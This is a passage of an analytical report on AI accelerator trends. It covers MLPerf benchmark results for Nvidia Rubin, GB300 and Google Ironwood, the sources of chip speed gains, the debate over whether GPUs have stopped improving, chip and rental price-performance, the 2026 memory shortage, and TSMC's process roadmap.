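| Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |
| Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 |
| Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 |
| Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |

With 1,024 chips in each system, Rubin is 1.94 times as fast as GB300. Going from 256 to 1,024 GB300 chips speeds up training almost in proportion, but the next tenfold increase makes it only 5.8 times faster. Ironwood also loses little efficiency up to 4,096 chips, but much more at 8,192.

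The best DeepSeek-V3 time also fell from 2.02 minutes in June to 1.38 in November, a 1.46-fold gain in speed. The November system had 1.25 times as many chips, so speed per chip rose about 1.17-fold. It is unclear how much of the per-chip gain came from software, because Nvidia's report on the round lists GB300 chips for the June system, while its *MLPerf Benchmarks* page mentions GB200.

Nvidia reports that Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip as GB300 across all seven tests in the November round, with a median of 1.5. Epoch dates Blackwell Ultra to August 2025, fifteen months before that round, so the median implies growth of about 38% a year. This is close to the long-run trend in peak speed, although one generation is a small sample and moving either date by a few months would change the rate a lot. The result is still good evidence that AI chips had not stalled by late 2026.

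The gain depends on the model. CoreWeave found Rubin 1.9 times as fast as GB200 on Llama 3.1 8B but 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia says memory heavily limits the training of large models like DeepSeek's, so memory improvements probably account for part of the difference.

The industry as a whole relies on larger numbers of chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the speed of a typical chip grows 36% a year, the number sold must grow about 1.8-fold a year to account for the rest.

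### Inference results and the limits of vendor tests

Rubin's gain is similar when running trained models. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a 72-chip Rubin system was 95% faster than GB300 in the September 2026 round. AMD took first place on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but it used a cluster of 512 MI355X chips, while Nvidia tested GB200 and GB300 in systems of 288. The result therefore does not show that AMD's chip was faster. Still, AMD has become more competitive. In mid-2025, IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* described AMD as one generation behind, because its newest chip only matched Nvidia's H200 on a popular test. In the September 2026 round, AMD's platform beat GB200 on one of the language models.

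Better software can raise benchmark results as much as a new chip does. Nvidia raised the training speed of GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip in three months, a 27% gain on the same hardware. HardverFokusz.hu reports software gains of up to 1.6-fold between two inference rounds. Comparing an old chip's result from an earlier round with a new chip's result from a later one therefore counts some software gains as hardware gains. Comparisons within one round are fairer, but they may understate a new chip's performance because engineers have had less time to tune its software.

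Companies also choose which tests to enter and which results to advertise. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) called the results of the April 2026 inference round only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different models, scenarios and system sizes. Google did not enter Ironwood in that round, and Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* notes that it had entered no TPU in the previous round either. MLCommons publishes the measured times, but CoreWeave calculated the figures of 1.9 and 2.7 itself, and MLCommons has not verified them. MLCommons also publishes companies' statements about their results, but its *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) includes a notice that these statements do not reflect its views.

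These biases affect comparisons between companies more than comparisons between Nvidia generations, since Nvidia tunes and selects its results every time. A harder problem for measuring long-run trends is that MLCommons keeps replacing the models to keep its tests relevant to current AI. In June 2025, MLCommons (2025) replaced its older test based on GPT-3 with one based on Llama 3.1 405B, which was itself no longer among the seven training tests by November 2026. As a result, no large language model stays in the suite long enough to give a ten-year record like the one for SPEC.

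## Where the gains in AI chips came from and which can be repeated

The growth in chip speeds could last for decades or end soon, depending on its causes. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published the most widely cited breakdown of those causes. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the H100. Peak speed rose roughly a thousandfold in a decade, from 3.94 to 4,000 trillion operations per second. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion. This trend is popularly called Huang's Law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (NVIDIA, *Heeding Huang's Law*).

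| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 16 | 32 |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 |
| Larger silicon area | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Dally's estimate that better manufacturing contributed only a factor of three in twelve years is probably too low. The K20X figure is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and at that precision, without matrix instructions, the H100 reaches 67 TFLOP/s, 17 times as much. Dally does not show how he separated the factors, but smaller transistors also make room for more arithmetic units, and newer chips draw more power. For programs that need 32 bits, peak speed grew only by this factor of 17, or about 33% a year. The remaining factor of 60 in the thousandfold gain came from doing a different kind of arithmetic.

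### Fewer bits per number

A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Halving the number of digits therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about 16 times the 0.2 picojoules needed to multiply two 8-bit ones.

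The resources needed to move and store a number fall only in proportion to its length, so an 8-bit number takes a quarter of the space and bandwidth of a 32-bit one. Peak speed also only doubles when the length halves. In slides hosted by ACM, the A100's matrix units reach 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits. The Next Platform attributes a factor of 4 to precision and 100 to architecture, which gives the same total as Dally's split.

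Four-bit numbers are less accurate because four bits can distinguish only 16 values. If those values are consecutive whole numbers, 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally's slides describe two ways to reduce the error. One is to space the values unevenly, with small gaps between small numbers, which lowers the worst error to 13% or even 9%. The other is to store a separate scale factor for each group of 16 to 64 numbers, so that a group of very small numbers can still use all 16 values. An 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers adds only half a bit per number.

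Developers already use these formats in large models. According to Wei (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs with 8-bit mixed precision, using 8 bits for part of the arithmetic and more for the more sensitive steps. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that the released version of V3's successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, stores its experts (the sections that take turns processing text) at 4 bits and its attention layers (which relate pieces of text to each other) at 8.

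Shrinking the numbers used in AI chips from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each of those doubled chip speed and models stayed accurate, chips would become four times faster. At the 36% annual growth in chip speed that Epoch AI found, that equals four and a half years of progress.

### Matrix instructions and the move to specialised chips

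Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts the energy for this at about 30 picojoules on a GPU, whatever the instruction does. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 2,000%. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices does far more arithmetic for the same overhead, which falls to 22% at 16 bits and 16% with 8-bit whole numbers. The total energy per unit of useful arithmetic is then:

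before: 1 + 20 = 21

after: 1 + 0.16 = 1.16

This is an 18-fold saving, and removing the remaining overhead would save only another factor of 1.16. Matrix instructions can still get larger. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin's matrix units have twice the 8-bit and 4-bit throughput of Blackwell's, largely because each instruction covers twice the length in one dimension. But doing that extra work in the same time takes more multipliers, so the gain depends on silicon area and power, and very little on reducing overhead.

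CPUs waste far more energy. In one design that Dally cites, an instruction uses 250 picojoules to perform an addition that itself needs only 0.032. Specialised chips were more efficient for decades, yet few buyers wanted them. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) attribute this to high fixed costs and the rapid improvement of CPUs. Designing and making a specialised chip with the latest technology cost about $80 million in 2018, which the maker had to recover from a small market. When CPUs improved by 48% a year, they could make up a twofold disadvantage in 1.8 years, so a buyer could wait for a better CPU instead. At 8% a year, the wait is nine years.

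Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a maker would have to produce for specialisation to pay. For a chip twice as fast as a CPU, the number fell from about 1,000,000 to 81,000 when CPU improvement slowed from 48% to 8% a year. For a chip 100 times as fast, it fell from 83,000 to 15,000. AI was an obvious candidate for specialised chips because it has all the properties they say favour them: many parallel calculations, a regular pattern, few memory accesses per calculation and tolerance for low precision.

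Their model also implies that switching gives a single jump in performance, because both kinds of chip use the same manufacturing technology. John Hennessy, the computer architect whose CPU estimates appear above, reached a similar view in slides from January 2026 published by Stanford, writing that the first decade of specialised architectures was near its end, with "easy gains largely harvested". Some of those gains came early. According to the slides, control circuits took up 30% of a typical CPU core but only 2% of Google's TPU v2, a chip from the late 2010s. For further progress, Hennessy calls for new algorithms, models and architectures together with better technology, all of which are harder to deliver than removing overhead.

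### Sparsity, silicon area and power

Sparsity is the weakest part of the thousandfold figure. Since the A100, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip two of every four parameters if those two are zero, which doubles the peak speed. To use this, a developer has to set half of the model's parameters to zero in that pattern without harming its accuracy. For a model without these zeros, the gain from the K20X to the H100 is 500-fold.

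The B200 added a different source of speed. It consists of two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Its peak is five times the H100's, but at 8 bits it is only 2.5 times as fast (10,000 against 4,000 trillion operations per second, both with sparsity). The fivefold gain therefore breaks down as:

5 = 2 (4 bits instead of 8) × 2 (two dies instead of one) × 1.25 (everything else)

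A manufacturer can put more dies in a package, but it has to make each one and the owner has to power it. By Dally's figures, speed rose 5,000-fold from the K20X to the B200 while energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the B200 draws about four times as much power.

Rubin is a better test of whether chips can still get faster without more dies or lower precision, because it has two dies and uses 4-bit numbers, as Blackwell does. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts Rubin's peak speed for 4-bit training at 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 3.5 times Blackwell's 10 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia's higher figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ for inference probably depends on a new feature that compresses data as the chip works.

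### The argument that GPUs have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed some of the most widely used methods for running models at low precision. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he claims that the performance per cost of GPUs peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since added "one-off features that exhaust quickly". The features he lists are 16-bit precision, matrix units, stacked high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves blocks of data to the arithmetic circuits, 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision.

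He expects the list to end for a physical reason. Useful computing requires both arithmetic and moving data to where the arithmetic happens. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the time it takes to move data depends on distance, which is why a large on-chip memory is slower than a small one built from the same circuits. He says that most of a chip's area already goes to memory, and that a designer could easily add far more arithmetic units, but there would be no data for them to process.

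Dettmers also thinks number formats are close to their optimum. In his research on low-precision models, he worked out which formats and group sizes perform best, and he says manufacturers have already adopted them. A new format would now save memory but slow computation, or speed up computation but use more memory. He still expects gains from faster stacked memory, packaging and the design of whole racks of chips, but he thinks the rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

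His argument rests on a more general claim that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply much of that growth for AI. Without them, he argues, developers have to pay for the growth themselves, which leaves one or two more years of scaling before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

### Testing the claim at constant precision and price

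Dettmers gives no prices or speeds to support the date of 2018. One way to test it is to compare later chips with the V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip that year. The table uses 16-bit speeds without sparsity, so it excludes gains from lower precision and from skipping zeros. The price would have had to rise by the factor in the last column to cancel the gain.

| Chip | Peak, TFLOP/s | Dies | Peak per die | Speed relative to V100 |
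|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 120 | 1 | 120 | 1 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 1 | 990 | 8.3 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,200 | 2 | 1,100 | 18 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 21 |

Suppose a V100 cost $10,000 and an H100 the $30,000 assumed earlier. The price then tripled while speed rose 8.3-fold, so each dollar bought about 2.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. That is growth of about 22% a year, and adjusting for inflation would raise it. Price-performance would have been flat only if the V100 had cost about $3,600. The next section covers actual prices, but these round figures would have to be badly wrong for price-performance to have peaked in 2018.

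The listed features don't fit the date well either. The V100 already had matrix units, and Dally's chart shows 16-bit arithmetic on the chip before it. Stacked memory has also kept improving, with bandwidth rising from 2 terabytes per second on the A100 to 3.4 on the H100 and 8 on the B200. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, lists 22 for Rubin.

The argument is much stronger for the years after the H100. Between 2022 and 2025, 16-bit speed per die rose by only 26%, or about 8% a year. Most of the growth in speed per GPU came from selling two dies as one GPU. If prices had been proportional to silicon area, price-performance at constant precision would have nearly plateaued in those three years.

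Rubin then broke the pattern, at least in peak speed, with a 3.5-fold gain at constant precision. That gain improves price-performance if Rubin costs less than 3.5 times as much as Blackwell. CoreWeave measured smaller gains on two models, 1.9 and 2.7 times the speed of GB200, so Rubin is the better buy for those models only if its price is less than 1.9 or 2.7 times as high, respectively. Nvidia had claimed a larger improvement, according to Tom's Hardware, saying that Rubin needs only a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's.

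A series of one-off gains can last a long time, which is a broader problem for Dettmers's argument. Hennessy's slides list what Google added to each TPU generation: stacked memory, water cooling, optical links and sparsity hardware, a larger network switch, and finally multiple dies with 8-bit arithmetic. Google could add each of these only once, yet 16-bit speed rose 50-fold over the series. Moore similarly predicted in 1975 that circuit "cleverness" was almost used up, and he was right to expect slower growth rather than none. Dettmers has good grounds for saying that particular sources of gains are nearly exhausted, but it is much harder to show that engineers will find no others.

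### Unused capacity in existing chips

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers use existing chips so poorly that better software and 4-bit training could greatly improve performance. Training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often reach only about 20% utilisation, and inference often reaches less than 10%.

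At 20% utilisation, perfect software would make training five times faster. The best result for multiplying large matrices on an A100 was 90% of the chip's peak, so 4.5 times is a more realistic ceiling. That would be a one-time gain, equal to about five years of chip improvement at 36% a year.

Utilisation is also low partly because of how developers calculate it. Nvidia's best result for training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300, mentioned above, was 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip. That is 66% of Blackwell Ultra's 16-bit peak, but only 33% of its 8-bit peak if that peak is about 5,000 TFLOP/s without sparsity, like the B200's. If a developer switches from 16 bits to 8 and trains 1.5 times faster, utilisation falls from, say, 40% to 30%, because the peak doubles.

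In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers stressed the time and energy spent moving data, and Fu stressed unused capacity. These are partly the same problem. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small memory on the chip. Software can reduce the number of trips to external memory, but each remaining trip still takes time and energy. Bandwidth often limits inference, so software probably can't recover much of the arithmetic capacity that goes unused there.

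For training, the evidence supports Fu. Dally reports that software alone made A100s up to 2.5 times faster on standard training tests over two and a half years. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, arguing that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. He says DeepSeek shaped its models' experts to suit the H100's generation of chips. But a hundredfold gain takes between six and seven independent doublings.

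Fu also points out that the models available in December 2025 lagged behind the hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips and the largest clusters of new chips had yet to produce results. This was a fair point, but it concerns the delay between a better chip and a better model. If chips stopped improving, the delay would only postpone the effect on AI.

Dally expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. His team's test chip performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion 8-bit operations for the H100. However, the test chip is tiny and lacks most of what a GPU contains, and it reached that figure at its lowest voltage, with half of its input numbers equal to zero. Its clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 MHz. If the lowest voltage goes with the slowest clock, as is usual, it would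 take nearly twelve times as much silicon to match the chip's throughput at its fastest clock while keeping that efficiency.

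## What a dollar buys: evidence from chip prices

Price-performance is the hardware measure that matters most for AI budgets. The best estimate for AI chips comes from a 2026 Epoch AI study, which found that a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. In 2026, after the study's data end, shortages of memory and AI chips pushed many prices up.

### Performance per dollar of the chips sold

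Epoch AI covered 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by their total price in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

A chip that sells in large numbers counts for more than an excellent chip that few people buy. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of about 15,800 trillion. At 8 bits it is twice as fast and gets the same score, so using shorter numbers doesn't normally raise a chip's score.

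The averages below follow from the study's quarterly figures. An H100 at its 2025 price counts as 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, buyers spent most of their money on H100s at nearly constant prices, and the average compute they got per dollar grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose by only about 2%, because most buyers had already switched. The next large gain depends on Rubin's price.

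The 49% estimate comes from fitting an exponential curve to all twelve quarters and has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth from the first quarter to the last was lower, at about 40% a year. The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run rate, since twelve quarters include only one full change of chip generation. Epoch AI still listed 49% as the current trend in November 2026, although the series ends in 2025.

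### How the method could flatter the result

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits cancels the benefit of lower precision only if halving the bits doubles the speed. Blackwell Ultra is an exception. Nvidia rates its peak at 2,500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and about 15,000 at 4 bits, which is six times as fast instead of four. Its score is therefore 40,000 trillion at 16 bits but 60,000 trillion at 4 bits. Epoch AI seems to have used the higher score, since in its data the GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra, offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. The 16-bit speeds don't explain that gain, because Blackwell Ultra is only 14% faster than the B200 at 16 bits and the GB300 is unlikely to be cheaper than the GB200.

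This makes a big difference to the comparison with the H100. A score of 60,000 trillion is 3.8 times the H100's. If the GB300 also offers 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, it must cost about 1.6 times the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, or roughly $42,000. That is 1.3 times what an H100 cost in 2023, after inflation. The two chips came out about three years apart, so price-performance grew as follows:

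by the study's score: 3.8 ÷ 1.3 = 2.9, or about 43% a year

at 16 bits: 2.5 ÷ 1.3 = 1.9, or about 25% a year

By this estimate, performance per dollar at the same numerical precision kept growing after the H100 because buyers got twice the silicon for 1.3 times the price. But developers who can't use 4-bit numbers gained much less than the headline rate.

The study also uses peak speeds, which can overstate real gains. It counts only the price of the accelerator, so it would miss a rise in the cost of the rest of the server. It uses a single price for every chip except the H100, so it misses later discounts and price rises for the others.

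Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so most of these chips have no market price. Epoch AI values them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the profit that a seller such as Nvidia would add. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Valuing the chips at cost raises the average but does not seem to inflate the growth rate. The average for the Nvidia chips that the study lists separately rose from 0.75 to 2.13 between the first and last quarters, or about 46% a year, which is faster than the 40% for all chips.

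Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance and costs 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars, so each dollar buys about 36 times as much performance. That is a gain of nearly 50% a year over nine years. Excluding the extra 4-bit speed lowers the gain to about 24-fold, or slightly more than 40% a year. The P100 came just before Nvidia introduced matrix units, so the comparison includes that large one-time gain.

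### Earlier warnings of a slowdown

Researchers have reported slowing price-performance before. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, compared prices with the theoretical speed of GPUs and with PassMark scores. Computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but by then a tenfold drop seemed to take about twelve years, equivalent to annual growth in price-performance falling from 78% to 21%. Grace was tentative because the sources for prices and speeds often contradicted one another.

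In 2022, Epoch AI analyzed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. For 26 GPUs commonly used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate partly reflected researchers choosing better GPUs over time. It also found that one version of Huang's Law, which predicts a 25-fold gain in five years, greatly overstated progress.

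In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) allowed the trend to change partway through. They measured the cost of CPU computing with SPEC scores and took their GPU data from Epoch AI's 2022 study. They report rates as base-10 logarithms, which the table shows as the yearly percentage fall in the cost of a fixed amount of computing.

| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
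| 2000–2005 | 36% | – |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% |

A 17% fall in cost equals a 21% rise in price-performance, so annual growth in GPU price-performance dropped from 39% to 21%. This slowdown was not visible in the single rate of 33%. The CPU figure for 2015–2022 is less reliable because it averages four benchmarks with conflicting results. Costs fell by 9% and 11% a year on the two that measure throughput, but rose by 15% a year on the one that measures floating-point speed. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work may have raised the price of machines with strong floating-point performance.

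These studies were right that 32-bit computing was getting cheaper more slowly, but 32-bit figures leave out matrix units and number formats shorter than 32 bits, which produced most of the gains in peak speed for AI. The newer rate of 49% includes those gains, so it does not show that progress sped up after 2022.

### Transistor costs and wafer prices

Another argument for stagnation starts with manufacturing costs. Companies such as Nvidia pay a foundry for each wafer, the disc of silicon from which it cuts the chips, so:

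cost per transistor = price of a wafer ÷ number of working transistors on it

Shrinking transistors makes each one cheaper only if the number that fit on a wafer grows faster than the wafer's price. According to consultancy estimates reported in Asterisk, this stopped happening in 2011, around the start of the 28-nanometre generation. If these estimates are right, the gains in AI price-performance since the P100 must have come mainly from chip design rather than cheaper transistors.

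Wafer prices are also about to rise. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, plans to charge 5–10% more from the start of 2027 because materials, equipment and overseas plants are getting more expensive, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. It might charge a further 10–15% for orders beyond a customer's original projections, according to Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. Taiwanese chip designers say they have been notified of increases from 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce expects the steepest rises for older 8-inch wafers, which aren't used for advanced AI chips.

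Increases of this size would hardly affect the price of an accelerator. Digital Trends' *TSMC might set up a price hike* puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $19,500. A standard 12-inch wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest printable size, so each die costs about $325. Even if half the dies were defective, the two working dies in a GPU would cost $1,300, and a 20% increase in the wafer price would add $260. That is less than 1% of the roughly $42,000 estimated above for a GB300. Most of the price pays for memory, packaging, development and profit.

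### The memory shortage

Memory prices have changed far more. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in accelerators is made of DRAM, which PCs and servers also use. HBM and ordinary server memory compete for production capacity, as Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) explains, so strong demand for either can make both scarce. The table gives TrendForce's estimates of how much DRAM contract prices rose from one quarter to the next.

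| Quarter | Increase |
|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 (forecast) | 90–95% |
| Q2 2026 | about 80% |
| Q3 2026 | about 40% |
| Q4 2026 (forecasts) | 10–20% |

The first two figures are for ordinary DRAM and come from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). The lower forecast comes from UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), and the remaining figures come from ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Together they imply that prices rose about fivefold by mid-2026, which matches the increase Sims reports, and about eightfold by the end of the year.

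Very little of this came from a change in the product. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung's average memory price rose about 40%, while its shipments grew by a few percent at most. TrendForce had originally expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise only 8–13% that quarter. A sudden jump in demand fits these figures much better than a gradual technical slowdown.

The shortage can also make new chips' specifications worse. ITHome says Nvidia is reportedly considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin. Each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more GPUs.

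Long-term contracts have started to slow the price increases. According to UDN, they now cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. But Sims notes that suppliers such as SK Hynix expect shortages to last into the next decade. Memory cells are also shrinking more slowly (covered in the next section), which makes it harder for supply to catch up.

### Rental prices

Many developers rent chips by the hour, and rents respond to shortages faster than purchase prices do. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar of rent therefore bought 28% less computing on the same chip than it had five months earlier.

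SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to growing demand, especially from AI agents and from image and video generation, and to the memory shortage. Server makers raised their prices by more than their extra memory costs. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new installations because they no longer expected to earn enough from them, which left fewer chips to rent.

Rents continued to rise after that, but the size of the increase depends on the source. In October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an earlier transaction price with a later advertised one would show a 29% increase even if neither rate had changed.

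The mix of chips on offer also affects the median rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median advertised rent for chips released since 2024 rising from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that increase must come from expensive Blackwell chips joining the group. Over the same period, the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

A single company's price list avoids both problems. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its rates by 17–21% on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The table compares its new rates with each chip's peak 16-bit performance. The B300 in the table is the Blackwell Ultra chip.

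| Chip | Rent per hour | Peak, TFLOP/s | TFLOP/s per dollar of hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.50 | 990 | 220 |
| B200 | $8.50 | 2,200 | 259 |
| B300 | $9.50 | 2,500 | 263 |

A Nebius customer who switches from renting an H100 to renting a Blackwell chip released three years later gets only 20% more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar. A buyer making the same switch at the 2025 purchase prices estimated above gets about 55% more. These figures leave out Blackwell's larger memory and 4-bit speed, which some customers would pay extra for. Still, during a shortage, the owner of a new chip can keep much of its advantage instead of passing it on to renters.

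Higher rental prices also make it worthwhile to keep old chips running. An owner who planned to use a $30,000 H100 for four years but keeps it for six gets 50% more computing for the purchase price. The same shortage can therefore give renters less computing per dollar while giving more to companies that already own chips.

### How much of the price is profit

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024 and 73.4% a year later, according to NVIDIA (2025). It was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so customers paid about four times the production cost.

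A high profit margin makes computing more expensive, but only a change in the margin affects how fast price-performance improves. Nvidia's margin hardly changed while Blackwell replaced the H100, so the improvement in 2025 came mainly from a lower production cost per unit of performance.

Nvidia's margin may also explain the TPU's apparent lead. If the GB300 earned Nvidia's average margin in 2025, it cost about 27% of its price to produce. At that cost, it would offer about 8.8 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 5.9 times for the TPU v6e. Competition could therefore improve price-performance even if chips stopped getting better. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve. This would be another one-time gain, equal to 1.7 years of growth at 49% per year.

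If technical progress had stalled, new chips would offer little more performance for the same production cost. In 2026, Rubin was much faster than Blackwell, while rental prices for existing chips rose, which points to scarcity. The cause makes little difference to a buyer, though, and a shortage lasting years could produce a hardware plateau without any technical limit.

Chip prices may rise further. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter. The German investor article *Nvidia Aktie* adds that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, called this the low point, because Nvidia is still filling orders on old terms and will introduce new pricing in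 its next fiscal year. Until sales data for 2026 include these prices, there is little basis for assuming the 49% trend has continued.

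## Manufacturing roadmaps and physical limits

A shortage can end once factories catch up with demand, but a limit on how small and efficient circuits can get would last much longer. The foundry TSMC has announced new manufacturing processes up to 2029. Each offers a modest improvement, so most of the progress in AI chips would have to keep coming from design. One estimate is that physical limits leave room for about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, but no published roadmap comes close to that.

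### What a process node is

A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology. It consists of the steps that turn a wafer into chips, the rules for how narrow and close together the lines may be, and a library of small ready-made circuits that customers use to build their designs. A company that moves a chip to a new node usually has to redo much of the design work.

Nodes used to be named after a length on the chip, such as the gate length. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC A16* calls today's names a commercial convention. In the "3-nanometre" generation, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023). TSMC's newest names use ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A14 stands for 1.4 nanometres. If these names were real lengths, going from 2 nanometres to 1.4 would double the number of transistors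 per unit area, but TSMC promises an increase of about 20%.

### The announced steps

TSMC's newest process in commercial production is N2, the "2-nanometre" process, and N2P is an improved version of it. N2 accounted for 8% of the company's sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The table lists the next steps, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) and TSMC (2026).

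| Node | Compared with | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 1.07–1.10 | +8–10% | −15–20% | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03 (logic only) | +3–4% | −8–10% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06 (logic only) | – | – | 2029 |

Production of N2 began in late 2025, and A14 will follow about three years later. A 20% density gain over three years is 6% a year. At that rate, the number of transistors per unit area doubles in about eleven years, compared with two under Moore's law. Energy efficiency improves faster, by 10–13% a year, because using 25–30% less power for the same work means 33–43% more operations per joule over the three years.

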